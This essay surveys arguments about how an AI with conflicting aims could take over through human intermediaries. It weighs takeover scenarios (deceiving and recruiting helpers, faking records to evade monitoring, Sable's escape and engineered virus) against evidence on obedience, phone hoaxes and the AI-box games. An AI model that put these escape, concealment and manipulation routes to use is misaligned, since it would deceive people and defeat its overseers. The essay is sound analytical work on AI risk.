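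Having many routes makes a catastrophe more likely, but by less than it would if the routes were independent. If five independent routes each had a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 41 per cent, and with twenty routes it would be 88 per cent. But every route on which an AI seizes power needs the AI to want something that people would not grant. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of that, and that each route then has an independent 20 per cent chance of success. Each route still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now 34 per cent with five routes and 49 per cent with twenty, and it cannot exceed 50 per cent however many routes are added.

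Sotala's version is therefore much less vulnerable to doubts about any single plan, including the chemists' doubts about molecular machinery. It does not change the second premise, that of conflicting aims.

Daniel Kokotajlo also tried dropping that premise. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), he considered software that helps people persuade others by analysing an audience, choosing what each person sees, chatting with them, or coaching a speaker during a conversation. Political movements and companies would adopt such tools because their rivals had. He suggested that if the tools got good enough, people's shared ability to work out what is true might decline so far that they could no longer deal with the risks of more advanced AI. This scenario doesn't require a general intelligence or an AI with goals of its own.

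Kokotajlo's scenario depends most on compliance and lasting power. Persuasion has to work on large numbers of people, and the resulting beliefs have to be hard to undo. Both are difficult to achieve when many competing groups have the same tools and promote different beliefs. The scenario also falls short of a takeover as defined here, since people with mistaken beliefs would still be in charge. It is better read as an account of how people might lose the ability to prevent a takeover later.

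### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

Karnofsky kept conflicting aims and gave up superior intelligence. His 2022 essay gets its force from a calculation that he based on a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Suppose that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ computer operations, and that running it takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power that trained it could then run it for

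10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

The AI's owner could get the same amount of work by running about 300 million copies for one year. As *AI could defeat all of us combined* points out, that is more than a thousand times the staff of Google and perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware. The inputs are guesses, but even if the calculation is a hundred times too high, three million skilled workers who never tire would still be a formidable organisation.

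Karnofsky returns to human intermediaries to explain how AIs could avoid having their computers switched off. The AIs would recruit allies through deception, blackmail or sincere promises to treat them well once the AIs were in charge. They would tell these allies how to make a lot of money and ask them to rent servers and buy property. This "AI headquarters" would officially belong to people, and from outside it might look like a firm that rents computers to trade shares. There, the AIs could make plans, develop weapons and recruit more people.

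Some of these allies would have to know what they were doing, which makes them a greater risk than Yudkowsky's parcel recruit. If each helper has a 2 per cent chance of going to the police, the invented figure used earlier, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one in a hundred does. The AIs could limit how many people know by having a few allies hire ordinary staff, who would think they worked for a trading firm and would have nothing to report.

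Karnofsky expected some warning signs but doubted that they would be enough. He compared the situation to a revolution, in which people go suddenly from grumbling to fighting once they see a chance of winning together. The comparison is fair about speed but less so about secrecy. Revolutionaries can meet where the government can't hear them, while AIs on a company's servers have to coordinate on machines whose owners can inspect the traffic, if they look and can understand it. He supposed that the AIs would get around this by finding security holes and faking the records. His argument depends on this, because having many copies is an advantage only if they work together. It also depends on the AIs' aims conflicting with people's, which he openly assumed for the sake of the essay.

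AI could gain a great deal of power without people losing an equal amount. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales separates power over someone, the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from the power to do things. An AI that works through people has power over them, but so does a good basketball coach, who uses it with the team's consent and for the team's benefit, and nobody would call the players disempowered. Bales distinguishes three things that people could lose: freedom from illegitimate control, the ability to build a decent life, and humanity's influence over where civilisation goes. An AI could become very rich by hiring people and leave their ability to build a decent life largely intact. Bales concludes that the most radical losses would require extremely strong forms of AI power, and that the case for expecting AI to get that far is still speculative.

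### Yudkowsky and Soares

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares went back to an AI that is cleverer than its opponents. They put more effort into the second premise than Yudkowsky had in 2008, and based it on how companies now make AI. Companies train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well on the tasks it gets, without writing its aims into it line by line. Many different sets of aims could produce the same good behaviour, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI will almost certainly not end up with the ones its makers wanted.

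The middle of the book tells a story about an AI called Sable. It escapes its company's control, steals money, rents computers and acquires human helpers, some of whom know they are dealing with an AI and many of whom don't. It delays making a more intelligent version of itself because it would itself face the problem of giving a successor the right aims. Eventually it has a virus made, which causes cancer across the world. The survivors are short of workers and desperate for cures, so they hand over more and more computing power and build the robots that will replace them.

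This last part changes the argument because it covers the years when an AI without molecular machinery would still need people. In the Sable story, people cooperate with the AI and build its replacement workforce because they want to survive a disaster, so few of them need persuading.

This route is more believable than a week with a mail-order recruit, but more steps can go wrong. The plan fails if the virus doesn't spread as intended, kills too many people, or is traced to its source in time. Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer the story as a forecast, and they repeat the chess comparison from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. Their case therefore depends on the first two premises, and the story of Sable won't persuade a reader who doubts that intelligence alone can overcome a bad starting position.

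### Instructions for ordinary work

All the writers so far had to explain how an AI would get people to do what it says. Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who writes about AI risk, thinks this will happen anyway, for ordinary economic reasons. His September 2026 post, *Teleoperated Humans*, argues that the near future of AI in the physical world has less to do with robots than with "computers telling people what to do". Many movements that are hard for a robot are easy for a person, and a person can also do things that law or custom doesn't let an AI do.

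His familiar example is satellite navigation, where the driver steers and deals with traffic while the software chooses the route. In his newer example, he asked Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, to guide him through getting a music app into Apple's Mac App Store. The AI worked out the steps, changed the program to fit Apple's rules and told him which buttons to click. He did the parts it couldn't, which were filming himself whistling, registering as a developer and tidying up the app's description. Apple accepted the app on the first attempt, which he doubts he could have managed alone.

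Kaufman expects the same pattern in trades where the movements are simple, timing is not critical and workers are paid mostly for their knowledge. He guesses that heating and air-conditioning work will come first, since it usually needs no licence, followed by electrical work and, much later, surgery. The AI wouldn't need to handle every task in a trade. If novices with camera glasses and spoken instructions from an AI could do 90 per cent of an electrician's work, the same number of electricians could cover ten times as many jobs by doing only the remaining tenth.

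An AI that could see through the recruit's glasses could catch a mistake in the laboratory procedure within seconds. This would help with a weak point in the 2008 scenario, which needs the procedure to work the first time. The parcels would still take a week, but fewer would be wasted.

This argument relies on the premises of access and compliance, and its channel is instruction. Kaufman noticed that he paid only loose attention while clicking through Apple's pages, mainly to be sure he wasn't doing anything stupid, and he expects people to stop doing even that as the systems improve. Workers with this habit would follow a harmful instruction as readily as a useful one if it looked like part of the job. The AI would not have to persuade or deceive them at the time, because they would already trust it.

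But Kaufman set the goal himself, and he gives no sign that the AI's aims conflicted with his. Even where an AI directs employees, he imagines a founder directing the AI, although AI agents can already be the customers on marketplaces such as RentAHuman. He also doesn't explain how a million separate, useful jobs would add up to power that people couldn't take back. His main worry is that AI-directed labour would speed up AI development and so leave society less time to prepare.

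### Where self-improvement stands

Writers now have some data on AI that improves AI, which they lacked for most of the argument's history. Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal records of test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

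The figure comes from an index that combines scores on many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the increase was 1.4 times.

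METR tentatively guesses that AI help accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

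Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published scores also come largely from tasks with clear answers, and progress on those may be weak evidence of skill at choosing accomplices or running a secret plan for a year.

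Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If computing power still adds one, algorithms must contribute three to double the total from two to four, so they have to improve three times as fast.

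Researchers' work is in turn only one ingredient of better algorithms, since they also need computers for experiments. In the simple model that Cotra uses, the two ingredients matter equally:

rate of discovery = √(research labour × experimental computing power)

If computing power follows its past trend, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, and she raises it to perhaps ten because the easiest discoveries have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. It is encouraging that these figures are close, but people are not very good at judging how much a tool speeds them up, and Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain.

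A doubled pace of progress could be the start of an intelligence explosion if the pace keeps doubling. If it doubles once and stays there, five years bring ten years' worth of progress at the old rate, but if it doubles again every year, they bring 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 years' worth. We can't tell which is happening from an average over one year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no clear bottleneck ahead, and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

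Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious about the explosion, though not about the speed. He splits the feedback loop into three links and asks what the assessment shows about each:

1. More capable AI does more research work. He thinks this link is much stronger than he used to believe.
2. More research work produces more research progress, even without extra computers. The doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing power stops any gain, but the shortage could still bite later.
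3. More research effort produces more capable AI. Here he sees only slightly stronger evidence than before.

An intelligence explosion requires the whole loop of AI improving AI to return more than went into it. Davidson thinks this could still go either way. He took the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that runaway growth will follow. Yudkowsky had long ago raised a similar question, whether each improvement leads to slightly more or slightly less than one further improvement. The evidence is better than it was in 2008, but it still doesn't settle the question.

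METR also measured something different from what Good and Yudkowsky described. In their accounts a machine designs its successor, whereas at Anthropic people use machines to help them design the next one. METR reported that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers had seen "signs of life". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low.

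Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI at Stanford, told Der Spiegel that people still choose which part of a system the AI should improve, and that the AI is not good enough at judging its own results. A program that can't tell a good change from a bad one may get stuck after its first round. The same article, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026), reported that AI wrote more than 80 per cent of the code at Anthropic but that developers had to check it line by line. Jeff Clune, who co-founded a company to build self-improving AI, gave the technology a 10 per cent chance of arriving within two years and a 50 per cent chance within five. He made this estimate in July, before METR's findings came out, and he has a commercial interest in the answer.

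Some researchers would rather keep people involved in AI research permanently. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's research laboratory, called full recursive self-improvement "currently theoretical" and proposed "co-improvement" as a better goal. Developers would train and test AI specifically on its ability to do research with people, from choosing problems to analysing errors. Weston and Foerster expect this to be faster, because people and AI are good at different things, and safer, because people could steer at every step. They offer no experiment that compares the two approaches. Competition may also work against co-improvement, since a company whose staff slow its AI down will be tempted to remove them from the research.

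Co-improvement would also leave open the route Vinge described in 1993. A researcher who accepts an AI's design for the next model is acting on its advice. If the AI increases her output tenfold and her hours for checking stay the same, she can give each change only a tenth of the attention. An AI whose aims conflict with those of the researchers could then shape its successor through people who approve its work in good faith.

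## Human cases and animal analogies

Until about 2020, no AI could talk well enough for anyone to see whether people would do what it asked. So writers who wanted evidence about compliance, the fourth premise, had to rely on analogies, usually to a persuasive human or a cleverer animal.

The early arguments relied mostly on comparisons with animals. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky answered the objection that success among people takes social skill as well as intelligence. He argued that social skills are also in the brain, and pointed out that chimpanzees don't become chief executives or professors. If a better brain gave humans better social skills than chimpanzees have, a mind better than ours should have better ones still. Decades-old studies of human obedience would have helped his case, but he didn't use them in his parcel scenario, and Vinge hadn't used them in his prisoner example.

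### Obeying a stranger

The most famous of these studies is the psychologist Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). Forty men from around New Haven thought they had come to Yale for research on memory. Each man tested a "learner" in the next room on pairs of words and gave him an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time from 15 volts to 450. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 he fell silent. If the man at the switches objected, the experimenter went through four set replies, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on", and stopped the session only if the man still refused after the last one.

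In Milgram's obedience experiment, none of the forty men stopped giving shocks before 300 volts, and 26 went all the way to 450. Fourteen psychology students had predicted that about 1 per cent would. Milgram had told the men that they could keep their $4.50 whatever happened, so the experimenter influenced them through instruction rather than payment. Giving the instructions took no great skill, since the experimenter was a high-school biology teacher in a grey coat, working from a script.

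An AI would usually have to give its orders remotely. Milgram tested remote orders, among many other variations of his experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of these variations, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6 per cent continued to the maximum shock, though the rate varied enormously from one to another.

| What Milgram changed | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
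| Someone else works the switches while the participant reads the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Nothing (the standard version, with the learner crying out next door) | 25 of 40 |
| The experimenter leaves, and recorded instructions take over | 15 of 40 |
| The experimenter leaves a phone number and goes | 9 of 40 |
| Two other "teachers", both actors, refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| The learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
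| The participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

Compliance fell by about half, to 24 of 80, when the experimenter was out of the room. That drop would be a serious problem for an AI that needed a whole organisation to obey it, but not for one that needed a single recruit. The top row is more worrying because nearly everyone carried on when another person did the harm, so an AI that split up a harmful job might meet little resistance. It would also have reason to keep its helpers apart, because almost everyone refused after two others did.

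Researchers dispute how much of this was real obedience. Milgram reported that his participants rated the last shocks as extremely painful. But Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, re-examined an unpublished analysis by his assistant and found that in 18 of 23 variations, people who fully believed in the pain gave lower shocks on average than people who had doubts. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) also describes recordings of 91 conversations held straight after the sessions. Most of the obedient participants said they had continued because they didn't think the learner was really being harmed. They had an obvious motive to excuse themselves this way, but their explanation fits the finding that people with doubts gave higher shocks.

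The explanation is also disputed. Jarrett (2017), in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous*, describes the leading theory as "engaged followership", in which people do bad things because they believe in the cause, here science. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy tested this on tapes of 136 sessions. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reports that no obedient participant followed the memory test's procedure throughout. They broke its rules in 48 per cent of their shock sequences, compared with 31 per cent for people who later quit. Most often they read out the next question while the learner was screaming, so he couldn't have heard it. That is hard to reconcile with devotion to memory research. Kaposi and Sumeghy suspect a kind of coercion, though they grant that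 tapes can't show motives. In *'Please continue'*, Kaposi adds that participants quit as soon as the experimenter seemed rude.

The two theories suggest different ways an AI could get people to obey it. If people obey because they share a cause, the AI would have to offer them one they find attractive, but if mild, polite pressure is enough to trap them, it would only need to apply that pressure patiently.

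*Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) argues that Milgram adjusted his procedure until it produced high compliance, edited his film to show the most spectacular cases, and benefited from his field's preference for bleak results. In three introductory textbooks, Lönnqvist counted about four times as many pages on topics like conformity and aggression as on helping and cooperation. A milder version of the experiment still produced the basic effect. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), 36 of 40 people in the usual role pressed all ten switches, though the scale ended at 150 volts.

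These criticisms weaken Milgram's own conclusion more than they weaken the argument about AI, because an AI doesn't need people who would knowingly torture someone. A participant who thinks "Yale wouldn't let anybody get hurt" is behaving just like an unwitting intermediary, who trusts whoever seems to be behind the order. So Milgram's work is weak evidence that people will obey orders they know to be harmful, but rather better evidence that they will do strange and unpleasant things for an institution they trust.

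### Orders by telephone

In an experiment that the psychiatrist Charles Hofling published in 1966, a "Dr Smith" whom the nurses had never met telephoned hospital wards and ordered twice the maximum labelled dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give it before an observer stopped them. But Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* notes that Rank and Jacobson did not get similar results in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew. Only two of their 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose. These nurses could also talk to colleagues as normal, so it is difficult to say whether that or their knowledge of the drug made them less likely to obey.

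Between 1994 and 2004, a man ran a much crueller version by telephone. He called American fast-food restaurants, said he was a police officer, and talked managers and others into strip-searching people, and in some cases sexually assaulting them. *Kentucky Court Reduces But Upholds Punitive Award Against McDonald's In Prank Rape* (Turley, 2009) quotes an appeal court's finding that he succeeded more than thirty times at McDonald's restaurants alone. Detectives put the total at 70 or more searches in as many as thirty states, according to the Louisville television station WHAS11. In the best-known case, the caller was at a pay phone over 600 miles away.

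He had about as much physical presence as an AI would. He also didn't pick obviously gullible people. CBS News quoted a trade newspaper editor who considered restaurant managers among the most cautious and street-wise people in the business and was amazed that they fell for it.

But these are only the calls that worked. Overlawyered's *strip search hoax* says that the caller would ring dozens of restaurants until he found someone who believed him. If one manager in thirty believed him, a rate I made up for illustration, seventy successes would mean about 2,100 calls, and about 2,030 managers who hung up and never appeared in a court case. Any similar rate would make the average manager look much more sensible than the newspaper stories did.

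This is a selection effect, so famous frauds are not good evidence that people in general are easy to fool. It is less reassuring about AI, because the caller needed only some people to comply and lost only a few minutes on each refusal. An AI could make thousands of such calls, provided that the people who refused did nothing more than hang up.

If the first few hundred targets had warned the rest, the hoax should have stopped working. McDonald's lawyers knew about the calls and had documented them, but the company did not warn its managers well enough. ABA Journal's *Appeals Court OKs $5M in Punitives for Victim of Phone Hoax* reports that the court thought proper training would probably have prevented one worker's three-hour ordeal. That call ended when a maintenance man refused to take part and the assistant manager finally phoned her own boss, which exposed the caller because he had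 claimed to have her boss on another line. Investigators later traced a phone card to a suspect in Florida, whom a jury acquitted.

Each hoax caller's power ended with the call, but money lasts longer. Between 2013 and 2015, a Lithuanian named Evaldas Rimasauskas got Google and Facebook to pay him more than $120 million by sending invoices in the name of a real hardware supplier, which their staff took for normal bills. He went to prison, and the companies recovered much of the money. This type of fraud is common, and American victims reported losing about $2.9 billion to business email fraud in 2023. An AI could finance a good deal with sums like that if it could avoid being caught.

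### Speeches and campaigns

The obvious historical evidence on large-scale persuasion comes from leaders who rose mainly by talking, and Adolf Hitler is the standard example. He joined a tiny Munich party in 1919, and his speeches soon became its main attraction.

In 2018 the political scientists Peter Selb and Simon Munzert estimated how much those speeches helped the Nazi vote. They gathered data on 455 of Hitler's public appearances from 1927 to 1933 and compared how the vote changed in places he visited and in similar places he didn't. The speeches made almost no difference, except for a modest gain before the presidential run-off of 1932, which he lost. The data start too late to show how he built the party, and a comparison between towns would miss any effect that spread across the whole country. Still, one would expect a large effect in this case.

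Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 because a few conservative politicians talked President Hindenburg into appointing him. They thought they could control him. An AI might do better to convince a few well-placed people that they are using it than to win over crowds, as Hitler did at his rallies.

Selection bias affects this example too. Munich had many agitators after the First World War, and we read about Hitler because he won power. We can't tell from his career alone how much of his rise came from his skill as a speaker and how much from being there when the economy collapsed.

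Studies of ordinary campaigning avoid this problem because they count the failures. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaign methods such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. In 2020 Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported 59 experiments on political advertisements, with about 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points. At that rate, a campaign would have to reach about 14 million people to gain 100,000 votes, even if its opponents did nothing.

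Kalla and Broockman did find some exceptions, including campaigns that put unusual effort into identifying persuadable voters in advance. An AI might do this far more cheaply than a campaign can. Researchers have since run controlled trials of AI persuasion, which test a persuader that can draw on much more information than a leaflet contains.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks we should expect the small effects. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are, if anything, too stubborn. They compare what they hear with what they already believe and ask whether the speaker knows the subject and means well. If they can't tell, they mostly keep their old opinion. On this view, demagogues and advertisers do best when they say what their audience already half believes.

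Mercier also points out that many false beliefs have little effect on what people do. In 2016 a rumour spread that a Washington pizzeria was holding children captive. Large numbers of Americans told pollsters they believed something of the sort, but most did nothing, or perhaps left the restaurant a bad review. One man drove there with a rifle to free the children. One such person among millions would be enough for Yudkowsky's parcel scenario, though not to win an election.

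A man on the telephone can get a manager to do something appalling, even though campaigns can barely move a vote, because he relies on trust the manager already has. A campaign tries to change people's minds on a subject they have views about, while they have weeks to think and another side is arguing back. The caller used the managers' existing trust in the police and kept them on the line so that they couldn't check who he was. This is compatible with Mercier's account, since trusting police officers is usually sensible.

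So the human evidence is much stronger for getting people to follow instructions than for mass persuasion. An AI that can pass for a boss, a bank or an official doesn't have to win an argument to get people to do what it says.

### Confiding in software and working for it

None of these cases involved a machine, and people might trust a machine less. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described in 1966, was an early hint that some people would not. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by reusing what the user typed. If the user typed "I am" followed by some words, for example, the script could reply "How long have you been" followed by the same words. Nothing in the program represented what those words meant. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges so that she could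 talk to it alone.

This is an anecdote, and since ELIZA never asked anyone to do anything, it is more relevant to access than to compliance. People will tell a program private things without much encouragement, and anyone who wants to persuade or blackmail them can use that information. Later surveys of AI risk could have used the anecdote, but it played no part in Vinge's or Yudkowsky's scenarios.

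Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small computer jobs such as labelling a photograph, in November 2005, nine months before Yudkowsky finished drafting his chapter. A customer's software can post a job with a fee, collect the answer, approve it and have Amazon pay the worker, without anyone on the customer's side reviewing it. Amazon advertised this as "artificial artificial intelligence". Yudkowsky imagined laboratories that take orders by email, but Mechanical Turk was closer to his idea of an AI recruiting an unwitting person, because software could already act as the buyer.

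In 2006 the artist Aaron Koblin used the site to buy 10,000 drawings of sheep facing left, at two cents each. Thousands of people drew them without learning what they were for. When workers found out that he was selling the drawings, some complained on a forum. Workers on the site later built Turkopticon, where they could review the people who gave them jobs.

Mechanical Turk is therefore evidence for the third premise, access, when access comes through payment. By 2005, a program with an account could hire many strangers without explaining much to them. But somebody had to open and fund the account, and the jobs were harmless and done on a screen. The workers also did start sharing information with each other, although at first they discussed pay rather than the purpose of the jobs.

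### Cats and emus

Critics of the argument also used animal analogies. In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his site Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski asked how Stephen Hawking would get his cat into a cat carrier. Even if Hawking had studied cats for his whole career, he could do nothing if the cat didn't want to go in. Cegłowski recognized that the example might seem unfair to a disabled man, but pointed out that an AI would also begin without a body and "would have to talk to people to get what it wants". His second example was Albert Einstein, whom he described as burly. Einstein could grab the cat, but this would have nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat might resist quite well. Cegłowski added that a mind very different from ours might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat.

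MIRI's 2017 *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* answers that Hawking could hire someone to catch the cat. An internet connection is enough to trade shares, rent computers, telephone people and take on freelancers, and an AI that needed a cat caught could find help on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, "like anyone else". MIRI adds that people act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so they are easier than cats to persuade, hire or blackmail through text alone.

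Stephen Hawking could barely move and spoke through a synthesiser, but his nurses and assistants would have put a cat in a carrier for him. They knew who he was and were really employed to help him. An AI would have to earn, borrow or fake that kind of standing.

People also have some defences that cats lack. They can ask who is paying, look up the sender, and warn their neighbours. An AI can reach people through language, but people also use language to check up on strangers, so this difference from cats can help either side. It helps the AI most when people are alone or in a hurry.

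Cegłowski's own talk offers another defence. He called himself "an incredibly persuadable person" who had listened to radio programmes about UFOs on night drives and arrived home terrified. He advised looking at who is talking as well as at what they say. If visitors in strange robes make an unanswerable case that a UFO is coming, his rule is still not to join them, because everything else about them suggests a cult. Someone who follows this rule is very hard to persuade, however clever the argument. MIRI replied that the same habit would have led people to bet against the Wright brothers. That is a real drawback, but most people could probably accept it when a stranger online wants something unusual from them. The rule does not help against a request that looks like ordinary work.

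Cegłowski's third animal was the emu. In 1932 Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to clear emus off farmland, but the birds scattered and the army gave up. The commanding officer said his men killed 986 of perhaps 20,000 birds, using 9,860 rounds. MIRI answered that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now they have traps, poison and birth control.

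Later events in Australia fit MIRI's answer better than Cegłowski's. The government beat the emus by paying people bounties to kill them, and hunters claimed 57,034 bounties in six months of 1934.

But people, unlike emus, study their defeats. After a fraud, a bank changes its procedures. An AI might learn faster, but it has to survive each failure to try again, a risk the Australian army didn't face against the emus. Repetition helps an AI if its early failures go unnoticed or look harmless. If they frighten people, the second encounter could be much harder than the first.

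Cegłowski also objected that ability belongs to whole civilisations more than to single minds. He said that if Intel's best chip designers were left on a desert island, it would be centuries before they could make a chip. MIRI replied that an AI needn't be a lone genius, because many copies could work together and share what each one learned. This answers the objection about single minds, but the stranded designers would already have all the knowledge they needed. They would still lack the factories, the suppliers and the people who run them.

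### Elephants and mice

A related objection targets the first premise. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small improvement in the brain gave humans their vast power over other animals. Davis (2014) replied in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expected the gap between an AI and humans to be like the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

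An elephant's brain weighs some ten thousand times as much as a mouse's, but elephants do not rule over mice. The elephant is an imperfect example of great intelligence without power, because its intelligence may not be proportionate to its brain size. Its brain is about three times as heavy as ours, but its cerebral cortex has only about a third as many neurons. Davis is still right that nobody knows in advance which improvements to a mind will bring power.

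MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that an AI's possible advantages, such as thinking a million times faster, are far larger than any difference between mammals, and that evolution could hardly have produced them. Davis had already written that running faster only saves time, and MIRI answered that saving time is exactly the worry. MIRI seems right about inventing things at a desk, but Davis's argument is stronger when an AI has to wait while people run its errands.

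Readers in the discussion under *Superintelligence 8* disagreed about what made humans powerful. One asked why general intelligence should get the credit when humans might instead have become better at passing on knowledge. Another noted that people 20,000 years ago were about as intelligent as we are but could do very little compared with us. A third replied that humans had by then spread over the whole planet, which chimpanzees never managed. If shared knowledge matters most, cleverness alone would give an AI less power than Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees suggests. But an AI that has learned from much of what people have written starts with human culture, unlike a chimpanzee.

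Davis also argued that a master manipulator has to understand what people consider moral, because someone who seems completely amoral will put them off. Davis could not see why it would be technically difficult to get an AI with that understanding to behave morally. MIRI replied that one can understand a stranger's motives without coming to share them. The restaurant hoaxes support MIRI's reply. The caller knew that managers would want to help the police, and he used their sense of duty against them. His case shows that understanding morality isn't enough by itself to produce moral behavior, but it doesn't show that it would be hard to make an AI act on what it understands.

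## Role-play tests: the AI-box games

Milgram's experimenter and the restaurant caller relied on the trust people already had in Yale and the police. An AI in a box can't rely on such trust, because its keepers know what it is and why they confined it. Yudkowsky nevertheless assumed in 2001 that such an AI could probably get out using only a text terminal. A year later he tried to support this by playing the AI himself.

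### The bet

The dispute took place on Extropians, an old mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology, and SL4, a newer one for discussing superintelligence. Subscribers kept proposing that researchers run an AI on sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they were convinced it was safe. Vinge had argued against much the same idea in 1993.

In *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a message to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky presented the disagreement as a dialogue. One speaker says he could simply refuse to let the AI out, and can't imagine anything that would change his mind. The other replies that a mind faster and better than a human one "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal", and offers to play the AI in a private chat. If the doubter doesn't let him out, he will pay the doubter $10.

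Two people had already accepted. Nathan Russell played for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July. McFadzean knew that Russell had let the AI out, but didn't think this proved anything about what he himself would do.

Some people on the list questioned the point of the test. Michael Wiik called it ridiculous and asked what would happen if the AI player lied, even when agreeing to the rules. Yudkowsky answered that the AI player couldn't win by cheating alone, because the gatekeeper had to announce the release. Colin Hales thought an AI able to argue its way past its gatekeeper would never be in the box to begin with. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but expected people to propose bigger boxes, such as a sealed laboratory, or to train an AI outside and box it afterwards.

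### The rules

The first two games had only two agreed rules, secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky wrote down the other rules after the second game, though he said he had followed the ones for the AI player all along.

The AI player may promise or threaten anything within the story, but may not offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time and may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets it out.

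Some of the rules help the AI considerably. The AI player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can provide one and it counts as working. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can say that the week has passed. There is only one gatekeeper, who has the power and the right to release the AI and may not consult friends. A real gatekeeper could test the cure and spend the week consulting colleagues.

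But the rules also remove some of a real AI's best chances of escape. A gatekeeper who accepts a blueprint for a dangerous machine has not lost, even if a real AI could use the machine to escape. The game therefore excludes Vinge's route, escape through helpful advice. It also leaves out the night janitor with a mobile phone, whom Yudkowsky mentioned as a possible weak point in a real laboratory.

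Yudkowsky said that this was not a fair game. It was meant to settle a disputed question, and if one side had no chance of winning, that would be an answer. The games therefore test only whether a person can persuade one forewarned keeper to do the one thing he has resolved not to do, which is a narrow part of the fourth premise, compliance.

### The results

Yudkowsky won both games in 2002. He later played three more, which he described in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008). People offered him thousands of dollars if he could get out, and he accepted after checking that they could afford to lose the money. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped. "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose," he wrote.

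The later games changed who paid as well as the amount. In 2002 a gatekeeper who gave in missed out on $10 or $20, while in the later games he had to pay. Yudkowsky also thought the later gatekeepers were curious rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them, which made them a poorer match for the original dispute. The one who let him out has since said that he didn't care about the money and wanted to see Yudkowsky's method. He also said he still favours boxing where it makes sense, so he gave in without changing his mind about the question the game was supposed to settle.

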